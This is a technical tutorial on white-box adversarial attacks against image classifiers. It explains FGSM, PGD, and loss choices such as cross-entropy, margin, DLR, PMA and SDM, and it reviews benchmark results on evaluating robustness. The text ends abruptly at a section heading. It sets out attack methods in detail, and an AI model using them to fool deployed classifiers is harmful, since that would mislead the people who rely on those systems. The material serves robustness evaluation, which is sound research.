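# Gradient Directions and Step Sizes in White-Box Adversarial Attacks

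## The optimisation problem and the gradient step

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, an attacker might take a photograph of a dog that a network labels correctly and shift the pixel values by amounts no viewer would notice, so that the network labels it a truck. A white-box adversarial attack is a search for such an input by someone who can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, the lists of derivatives that give the effect of a small change in each pixel. Evaluators run these attacks to estimate how often a classifier stays correct under the worst change of a given size. The attack is a numerical optimisation, and if it stops short of the best answer, the model looks safer than it is.

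### What the attack searches for

A classifier takes an input x of d numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072.

A claim of robustness is meaningful only with a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this statement the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker usually aims for any wrong label, but in a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model. This pessimistic assumption comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm. It is also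 useful in practice because a model that withstands an attacker with complete knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

The attacker's capabilities are defined by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attack may make, measured in some norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot by changing the others less. The common setting for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel value. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also uses this setting.

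Researchers don't expect real attackers to keep their perturbations within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues call the restriction "highly limited", but defend it because it is well defined and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under anything more realistic. The choice of a single ε is harder to defend. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving ε away from the benchmark value changes the rank of nearly every published defence. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

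The attacker wants a change δ of size at most ε such that x + δ is still a valid image and the largest logit no longer belongs to the true class y. The predicted label changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes the standard solution, which is to choose a differentiable substitute J, called the attack loss, and maximise J(x + δ) over the allowed changes. J is usually the cross-entropy loss from training, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class.

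Some papers ascend the loss J, while others define an adversarial loss as −J and descend it, which gives identical steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call their attack projected gradient descent even though it increases J, because they describe it as descent on the negative loss.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

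Robust accuracy is measured as the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. This is an upper bound on the share for which no allowed change causes an error, which is what evaluators want to know. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can check this by running the model on the altered image. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable.

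Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Evaluators have made this mistake often. In 2020 Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and nearly every one scored lower than its paper had reported. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that, among the 49 deterministic defences, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. AutoAttack has since been beaten too. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues built attack ensembles that match or exceed it on most of the 13 defences they held out for testing. They point out that a high score under AutoAttack could come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the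 score alone is not enough to tell which.

Every attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so combining several attacks can only tighten the bound. The evaluator has to combine them input by input. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the model isn't robust on any of the images. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each example before averaging.

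### The best small step under each norm

Write g for the starting gradient, the gradient of J at the unmodified input. For a small enough change,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g · δ,

where g · δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ over all pixels. The best first-order step is whichever δ makes that sum largest within the budget, and the answer depends on the norm.

Under ℓ∞, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the problem splits into d separate one-pixel problems. The solution to each is to move the full distance ε, upwards if gᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. Hence δ = ε · sign(g), and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) gives the same maximiser and value. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) states that where a derivative is zero, any move within the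 limit is equally good.

The ℓ∞ constraint limits the change to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow another to change more. This is why the attack can discard the sizes of the derivatives and move a pixel with a tiny derivative as far as one with a huge derivative.

Under an ℓ2 constraint, the pixels share one budget, so the best perturbation depends on the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs. The product g · δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when δ points along g and has length ε, which gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂ and a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general rule that the largest first-order gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2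 is its own dual.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes the ℓ∞ step once, at full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)),

with any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1 clipped back into it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it, and its cost is a single gradient computation. In their 2014 tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it drove a maxout network (an early neural-network design) to an error rate of 89.4% at ε = 0.25. Evaluators now treat it as the lowest bar. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes a model that fails against FGSM as not robust in any meaningful sense, and passing it earns little credit.

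Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) ).

For an ℓ2 budget, the normalised gradient replaces the sign. The starting point x₀ is either the unmodified input or a random point within the budget. P is the projection onto the nearest allowed point, which has a simple formula for both common norms. Under ℓ∞, the attack clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Under ℓ2, if the total change is longer than ε, the attack scales the change down to length ε. The attack also clips pixels to between 0 and 1. This never breaks the budget, because the original pixels are already in that range, so clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value.

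If the gradient had the same signs everywhere within the budget, PGD would take many small steps to reach the same corner that FGSM reaches in one. PGD's advantage over FGSM therefore comes entirely from the gradient changing along the way.

Optimisation theory measures that change with a constant L. A function J is L-smooth if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖∇J(x′) − ∇J(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂.

A small L means that the gradient changes slowly, and L = 0 means that J is linear. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) extends the definition to any norm. The version that suits sign steps measures the distance between inputs in ℓ∞ and the difference between gradients in ℓ1, with its own constant L∞. Smoothness limits the error of the linear approximation to half the constant times the squared size of the change. FGSM therefore increases J by at least ε‖g‖₁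 − L∞ε²/2, and no allowed change can increase it by more than ε‖g‖₁ + L∞ε²/2, so FGSM falls short of the best possible attack by at most L∞ε².

A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is piecewise linear. Its gradient jumps where the linear pieces meet, so no finite L exists, and a theorem that assumes smoothness describes such a network only approximately.

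### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

The simplest case is a linear classifier with a single score, s(x) = w · x + b, which answers correctly when the score is positive. In an example with 3,072 input values, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 8/255, about 0.031. The gradient of the score is w at every x, so the sign step is exactly optimal.

An attacker who moves one pixel by the full allowance changes the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. If the attacker moves all 3,072 pixels in the direction that lowers the score, these changes add up to a drop of about 0.96 (ignoring pixels too close to 0 or 1 to move the full distance). If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the standard deviation of the total change is only √3072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017, which is smaller than the 0.96 drop by a factor of √3072, roughly 55.

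Suppose the unmodified image scores 0.5. The sign step flips the label by a wide margin, whereas a random pattern of the same size would have to shift the score by nearly 29 standard deviations to flip it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the ℓ2 counterpart. For an affine classifier (linear plus a constant), a change in a random direction must, with high probability, be on the order of √d times longer than the worst-case change to flip the label. They extend the result to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved. So a model can withstand heavy random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to the original image.

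### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme non-linearity. With n inputs and an average weight size m, the sign step changes a unit's activation by εmn, which can grow in proportion to n while ε stays fixed. Designers choose components such as ReLUs because near-linear behaviour makes training easy, so a fast attack derived for a linear model ought to work on a deep one. FGSM did work, and Goodfellow and colleagues took that as evidence for their explanation. If the strong form of that explanation is right, an evaluator needs only one gradient and can skip the iterations.

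The effect of the sign step grows in proportion to n, the number of inputs, only if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation makes each weight smaller as n rises, in proportion to 1/√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so the effect would be 49 times as large with fixed weights, but it is seven times as large with weights at their usual starting scale. They prove this square-root growth for a wide class of networks at initialisation. In their 2018 experiments, it persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

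Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the dimension argument. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep their distributions as n grows, the clean score w · x grows too, and the ratio between perturbation and score stays constant. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels, and the change per pixel needed to fool them hardly differed. The clean score grows with n when trained weights line up with the strokes of a digit, but with random weights it is a sum of mostly cancelling terms and grows more slowly than the change produced by the sign step.

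Tanay and Griffin's stronger objection is that linear behaviour alone does not guarantee adversarial examples. They constructed two classes of images with noise on the left half, where the right half is solid black in one class and solid white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images relies only on the right half, and pushing an image across its boundary turns that half visibly grey, so a person would also hesitate to classify it.

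Experiments can test whether deep networks are close to linear around an image. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed every linear piece that a ReLU network passes through on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradients along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. This rules out the claim that both images lie on one linear piece. It is less damaging to FGSM itself, because Goodfellow and colleagues require only that the step have a positive dot product with the gradient and that ε be large enough. The dot product can stay positive even when thousands of derivatives change substantially.

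Salvatore and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, and they treat PGD's superiority over FGSM as evidence against the linear explanation. They propose a geometric explanation, in which the inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, so every image lies close to every class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect instead that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. An evaluator does not need to settle this dispute, but does need to find out how far the starting gradient can be trusted on the model under test.

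The evaluator first chooses the loss, because it determines what the gradient points towards, and then decides whether one gradient at the starting input is enough. If it is not, the evaluator considers how far the iterations can be expected to converge and how the step size should change as they run. The next decisions are how many starting points to use and whether gradients taken at random or at other inputs can replace some of that work. If the attack still fails, the evaluator checks for gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

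## Choosing a loss whose gradient points towards an error

An attack that uses gradients to increase the loss J can fail even when an adversarial example lies within the budget. Sometimes the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops changing the input. At other times the gradient leads to an input that has a high loss but is still classified correctly. Cross-entropy, the usual choice of J, is prone to both failures, and researchers have proposed several replacements.

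### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for the probability that the model gives it, which is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all classes. The cross-entropy loss is

J = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^zⱼ.

The gradient of the last term with respect to the input is Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ. The probabilities sum to 1, so the whole gradient simplifies to

∇J = Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes i.

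Each bracket is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the probability of its wrong class. The weights sum to 1 − p_y, so the gradient is close to zero when the probability of the true class is close to 1.

In exact arithmetic, a very small cross-entropy gradient would not matter to an ℓ∞ attack, because the sign step ignores the size of each derivative. But most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. Suppose the highest wrong logit is 18 below the true one, and the other wrong classes have negligible probability by comparison. The true class then has a probability of about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the ∇z_y part of the gradient becomes zero. If the gap is 110, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, and so does the rest of the gradient. The attack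 then changes no pixels, because the sign of zero is zero.

A model can have gaps this large without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 makes every gap 1,000 times as wide without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect of this scaling in 2020 on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which gave four classifiers with identical predictions, and attacked each with 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Simply dividing the logits made the measured robust accuracy far more realistic.

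The paper's other tests of the same network show the size of the error. The network classifies 81.30% of unmodified test images correctly. PGD on cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 78.94%, even with five random starting points, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%.

### Rescaling the logits at every step

An evaluator doesn't know the right divisor in advance, and it may differ between images. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives one for each image at each step. The method multiplies the logits by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits, and then computes the cross-entropy as usual, treating Δ as a constant when differentiating.

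While the model still classifies the image correctly, the part of the gradient that raises the runner-up over the true class has the coefficient c(1 − p_y), with p_y computed from the rescaled logits. Yu and colleagues assume that the rounding error has a fixed upper limit for a given number format, so the relative error is smallest where this coefficient is largest. The coefficient is small if c is too large, because 1 − p_y shrinks exponentially, and also if c itself is too small, so the best value of t lies in between. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes this value at every step, with separate formulas for images that the model already misclassifies and for targeted attacks.

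In 2023, Yu and Xu proposed a simpler version, MIFPE, which fixes t at 1. The theory suggests that this loses little compared with letting the gradient round to zero. With two classes, the coefficient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28, and t = 1 gives 97% of the peak. In a ten-class problem where all nine wrong classes are equally close, the best t is about 2.1, and t = 1 gives 70% of the peak. In the 2025 experiments, T-MIFPE lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points more than MIFPE, and it did slightly worse on two ImageNet models.

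Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient, because the weights pᵢ depend on the scale of the logits. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the two largest logits are 3.8 and 3.6, and the leading wrong class has 62% of the total weight under ordinary cross-entropy. The best rescaling multiplies the logits by about 6.4, which raises that share above 99%. Nothing was close to rounding to zero in this example, so if the rescaled attack does better on such an image, it is probably because it concentrates on one wrong class. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would separate this effect from the effect of rounding.

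### Losses that use logits directly

The margin loss avoids probabilities altogether. It comes from a 2017 attack by Carlini and Wagner, so many papers call it the CW loss:

M = z_m − z_y,

where m is the wrong class with the largest logit. M is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. Its gradient is ∇z_m − ∇z_y, with no probability in front, so the model's confidence doesn't shrink it.

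Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither cross-entropy nor the margin loss. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes both. For the margin loss, this multiplies the gradient by the same constant and leaves its signs alone, so only a factor extreme enough to exceed the range of the number format could stop a sign attack. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove even that weakness:

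DLR = (z_m − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. An added constant cancels within each difference, and a positive factor cancels in the ratio. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive after an error. It needs at least three classes.

With only two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, so the two losses produce the same sign steps, apart from rounding. With more classes they can differ, because the margin loss uses only one wrong class and cross-entropy averages over all of them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) found that the two performed about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases.

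An attack can fail if it follows only one wrong class. Gowal and colleagues give an example with three classes and a one-dimensional input. As the input moves right, the score of one wrong class gets closer to that of the true class but cannot exceed it within the budget. As the input moves left, the score of the other wrong class does exceed it. The margin loss follows whichever wrong class scores highest at the current point, so an attack that starts on the right moves to the right-hand edge and fails. Cross-entropy can fail in the same way. The remedy is to target each wrong class in turn.

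### How the losses compare across models

Croce and Hein compared the three losses in 2020 on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They used APGD, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. For models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

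Some large failures on individual models don't show up in the averages. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while a targeted version of DLR reduced it to zero. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model, but DLR was at most about five points worse than the margin loss, so DLR is the safer choice if an evaluator can run only one of the two.

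Cross-entropy is still the best of the three on some models. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 44.56%, compared with 46.03% for DLR. It also beat DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomised defences. With these defences, an input that only just crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next random draw. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the first error, so the error is more likely to persist on later draws.

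Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 100 iterations of PGD and added their own loss. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Three of the models come from variants of adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
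|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adversarially trained network (WRN-70-16) | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| Network by Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| YOPO, a faster form of adversarial training | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| MMA, adversarial training that enlarges margins | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

Rescaling almost completely fixes cross-entropy on the Atzmon network, which is strong evidence that numerical error caused the original failure. On the YOPO and MMA models, cross-entropy beats both logit-based losses even without rescaling. Changing the loss is not enough on the MMA model, where T-MIFPE still overstates robustness by more than seven points. On another MMA network, Croce and Hein eliminated most of a similar overestimate by targeting one class at a time.

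No loss works best on every model, so Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos switch between losses within one run in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022). With 100 iterations and no restarts, this beat the single-loss versions of PGD on all 25 models they tested. They suggest that switching makes the search visit more distant points. They also describe a problem with cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses that Ma and colleagues call gradient imbalance. Each loss combines several logits, and if one logit has a far larger gradient than the others, it determines nearly the whole step. An attack that uses the margin loss might then lower the true class's logit but barely raise a rival's.

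### A high loss with the correct label

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but whether the model misclassifies an input also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. A misclassified input has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. With ten classes, the true class of a correctly classified input has a probability of at least one tenth, so the loss is at most log 10, or 2.30. Between 0.69 and 2.30, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the attack has succeeded.

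*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this range, with one image perturbed in two ways, both within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model still classifies the first version correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.196. The true class has a probability of 30.25%, the leading wrong class has 20.24%, and the rest is spread over eight other classes. The model misclassifies the second version because a single wrong class has 57.45%, but the loss is lower, at 1.057, because the true class has a probability of 34.74%. An attack that keeps whichever input has the higher cross-entropy would therefore keep the first version, which doesn't fool the model.

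To measure how common this is, Liu and colleagues looked for images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed and another attack succeeded. On three CIFAR-10 networks, they found between 173 and 215 such images, depending on the network and the other attack. The images produced by the failed PGD attacks had a cross-entropy loss 0.10 to 0.20 higher on average than those produced by the successful attacks. They put the overall rate at 1.5% to 3%.

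The margin loss also fails on some images where cross-entropy succeeds. On a ResNet-34 network, PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 1.84% of the images where the Carlini–Wagner attack didn't, while the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 1.57% where PGD didn't.

### The probability-margin attack

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, combine features of cross-entropy and the margin loss. Their probability-margin loss is p_m − p_y, where m is again the leading wrong class, and its gradient is

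p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_m ∇(log p_m).

The first gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy and pushes the true class down, while the second pushes the leading wrong class up. The ordinary margin loss has the same two terms, each with a weight of 1. While p_y is much larger than p_m, the attack behaves mostly like cross-entropy and does not determine which wrong class will overtake the true one. At the decision boundary the two weights are equal, so the gradient has the same direction as that of the margin loss.

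This does not solve the problem of overconfident models. When p_y is close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient and p_m are both close to zero, so both parts of the sum vanish. Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 leading models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. These models are adversarially trained, so the tests do not show whether the loss avoids the kind of failure that Croce and Hein found in the Atzmon network.

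In a 2024 paper, plain PGD gave lower robust accuracy on all 29 models with the new probability-margin loss than with cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss. The new loss beat the best of the three by 0.03 to 1.56 points, with the larger gains on ImageNet. But PGD with MIFPE and PGD with alternating losses each beat PGD with the probability-margin loss on 28 of the 29 models, which weakens the case for this particular loss.

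The full probability-margin attack, or PMA, does better because it also changes the loss during the run. By default, it uses the first 25 of its 100 steps only to lower p_y and the other 75 to optimize the complete loss. PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model, in about 3% of the running time. Combining it with a targeted version of APGD gave lower figures than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by at most 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

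That speed makes very large tests practical. Xie and colleagues selected a million images from a collection of captioned web pictures and attacked five ImageNet models on them. They estimated that AutoAttack would take several months on the full set, so they ran it on a random 10,000. The pictures have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the model's prediction. By this measure, the models withstood PMA on more than 59% of ImageNet test images but on less than 19% of the new ones. PGD with cross-entropy overstated robustness on the new images by 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points compared with PMA.

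The models fell from 59% to 19% because web pictures differ from the images they were trained on. Many of the pictures may show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, in which case the original prediction was probably a weak guess and easy to change. Xie and colleagues present the fall as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, but the number of images can't be the cause. A random sample of 10,000 would estimate a figure near 17% with a standard error of only about 0.4 points, and AutoAttack's results on its 10,000 images were within 0.8 points of PMA's.

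### The staged losses of SDM

Liu and colleagues designed sequential difference maximization (SDM) to address high-loss inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Its overall goal, like PMA's, is to maximise p_m − p_y. They argue that maximising this difference directly tends to end in a local optimum, so they divide the run into stages, each starting from the previous stage's result.

The first stage maximises −p_y. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so this stage takes the same sign steps as ordinary PGD, again apart from rounding. Stage n, for n of 2 or more, uses a ratio. Until the model makes an error, the ratio is

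(p_m − p_y) / (p_m − p₍ₙ₎),

where p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-largest probability and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. The numerator is negative, so the attack can increase the ratio by bringing p_m closer to p_y or by making the denominator larger. From the third stage onwards, the second option means pushing p₍ₙ₎ down, which frees probability for the leading wrong class. After an error the formula changes form so that it still pushes p₍ₙ₎ down.

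As long as the model is right, the second-largest probability is p_m, so the denominator in the second stage is only the constant and the attack maximizes p_m − p_y. SDM's first two stages therefore use the same two losses, in the same order, as a standard run of PMA. SDM adds later stages and repeats the whole cycle. A run of 500 steps has four cycles, each with five stages of 25 steps.

Liu and colleagues compared SDM with APGD at 500 steps each, and report that the two need about the same computation per step. APGD's steps were split into ten restarts of 50. Across two network designs, three datasets and four kinds of adversarial training, SDM's ℓ∞ success rate was on average 4.3 points higher than APGD's. The gain was 1.5 to 3.9 points on models from standard adversarial training and 3.7 to 6.1 points on the others. With 100 steps on six ImageNet models of other designs, the gain averaged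 1.24 points.

These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the stages. Liu and colleagues do not name the loss that APGD used, and the choice of loss matters a great deal. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss and a fixed step size, beat APGD in 21 of the 24 ℓ∞ comparisons, and SDM's average lead over Carlini–Wagner was only 1.8 points. APGD with a margin or DLR loss might have closed much of the gap with SDM. The comparison also does not include PMA or MIFPE, the competitors closest to SDM in design.

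Liu and colleagues also chose the number of cycles and stages by measuring success on some of the models they later used for the comparison. This probably matters little in long runs, because the alternatives they tried differed by less than 0.1 points at 50 steps. They acknowledge that a new kind of model may need different settings.

SDM's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 16/255 and above, APGD's success rate was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than SDM's, although both attacks succeeded on more than 92% of images. At the usual budget of 8/255, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images against a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training. Running both PGD with cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and counting an image if either succeeded, gave 58.12% with twice as many steps.

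## Why one gradient step is enough on random networks

After choosing a loss, the evaluator has to decide whether to use only the gradient at the starting input or recompute it during the attack. Mathematicians have largely answered this question for networks with random, untrained weights. With high probability, a single gradient step that is tiny compared with the input flips the prediction. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved this for networks with one hidden layer in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their argument also gives a condition under which one step works on any network, trained or not.

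### The random network

The network has a single output, or score:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x), summed over k hidden units.

Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the input with its weight vector wᵢ, applies an activation function ψ such as the ReLU, and multiplies the result by a sign aᵢ. The network's width, k, is the number of hidden units. The entries of wᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so each wᵢ has a length of about 1. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is any fixed vector of length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. For an input with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

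The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. An untrained network has not learned to classify correctly, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input whose predicted class differs from that of x. The attacker steps along −∇f(x) to lower f(x) if it is positive, or along ∇f(x) to raise it if it is negative. The step follows the gradient itself, as in an ℓ2 attack.

### Output, gradient and curvature

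The proof depends on the sizes of three quantities when d is large, the first of which is the output f(x). Squaring f(x) gives a sum over pairs of units, and the random signs make the terms for two different units cancel on average. This leaves the average of ψ(X)² for a standard Gaussian X, so |f(x)| is of order 1 at any width.

The gradient is (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ′(wᵢ · x)wᵢ, and the same cancellation applies. Its squared length is close to the average of ψ′(X)², which is also a constant. For the ReLU, both averages are 1/2. Because the output and the gradient are both of order 1, a step of constant length would take the output through zero if the gradient stayed the same along the way. The input has length √d, so the relative change in the input is only about 1/√d.

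Whether the gradient stays the same depends on the curvature, which is the matrix of second derivatives (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ″(wᵢ · x)wᵢwᵢᵀ. Along one fixed direction u, each term contains the factor (wᵢ · u)², which is about 1/d, so the curvature is also about 1/d. But the proof has to allow for the worst direction. The number of distinct directions on a sphere grows exponentially with d, and the largest of that many roughly Gaussian values is about √d times a typical one, so the worst curvature is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

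The gradient therefore changes by at most about 2/√d over a step of length 2. With d = 3,072 inputs, that is 0.036, while the gradient's length is of order 1 (ignoring constants and logarithms). The network is close to linear at all distances much shorter than √d, a range Bubeck and colleagues call the mesoscopic scale. The function may be very complicated at distances comparable to √d, but the attack moves only a distance of 2.

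### The linearisation lemma

A short lemma turns a steady gradient into a flipped prediction. Write g for ∇f(x), and suppose the attacker wants to change the score by h. The linear approximation suggests the step δ = hg/‖g‖², because then g · δ = h. This step has length |h|/‖g‖. Let r be the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance of x, which is the maximum of ‖∇f(x + v) − g‖/‖g‖ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ |h|/‖g‖. Then

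|f(x + δ) − (f(x) + h)| ≤ r|h|.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ, through the points x + tδ as t runs from 0 to 1. At each t, the score changes at the rate δ · ∇f(x + tδ). This gradient is g plus its difference from g. The g term contributes δ · g = h. The difference term contributes, in absolute value, at most ‖δ‖ times the length of the difference, which is at most (|h|/‖g‖) × r‖g‖ = r|h|. The rate is therefore always within r|h| of h, and so is the total change. The argument also works for ReLU networks because, although their gradients jump, their outputs are continuous and piecewise linear, so integrating the rate over t still gives the total change.

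Suppose the score is 1, the gradient has length 1, and the attacker aims for a change of −2, which would bring the score to −1. If the gradient varies by at most 20% along the way, the change is off by at most 0.4, so the score ends between −1.4 and −0.6 and the prediction flips. If the gradient varies by 50%, the change can be off by as much as 1, so the score could end anywhere between −2 and 0 and the lemma no longer guarantees a flip. For example, if the slope halves immediately after x and stays there, the score falls by only 1, to 0.

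In general, the lemma guarantees a flip when r < 1 − |f(x)|/|h|. When f(x) = 1, aiming for a change of −4 instead of −2 raises the tolerable variation from 50% to 75%, but the step is twice as long, so the gradient can change more along it. On the smooth random network the longer step hardly matters, because r grows only in proportion to |h|/√d.

The lemma describes an ℓ2 step, but a similar argument covers the sign step of FGSM, because the bound on the gradient's change applies in every direction. The entries of the gradient behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers, so a sign step achieves √(2/π), or about 80%, of the first-order gain of a gradient step with the same Euclidean length. To match that gain, the sign step has to be about 25% longer.

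### The two theorems

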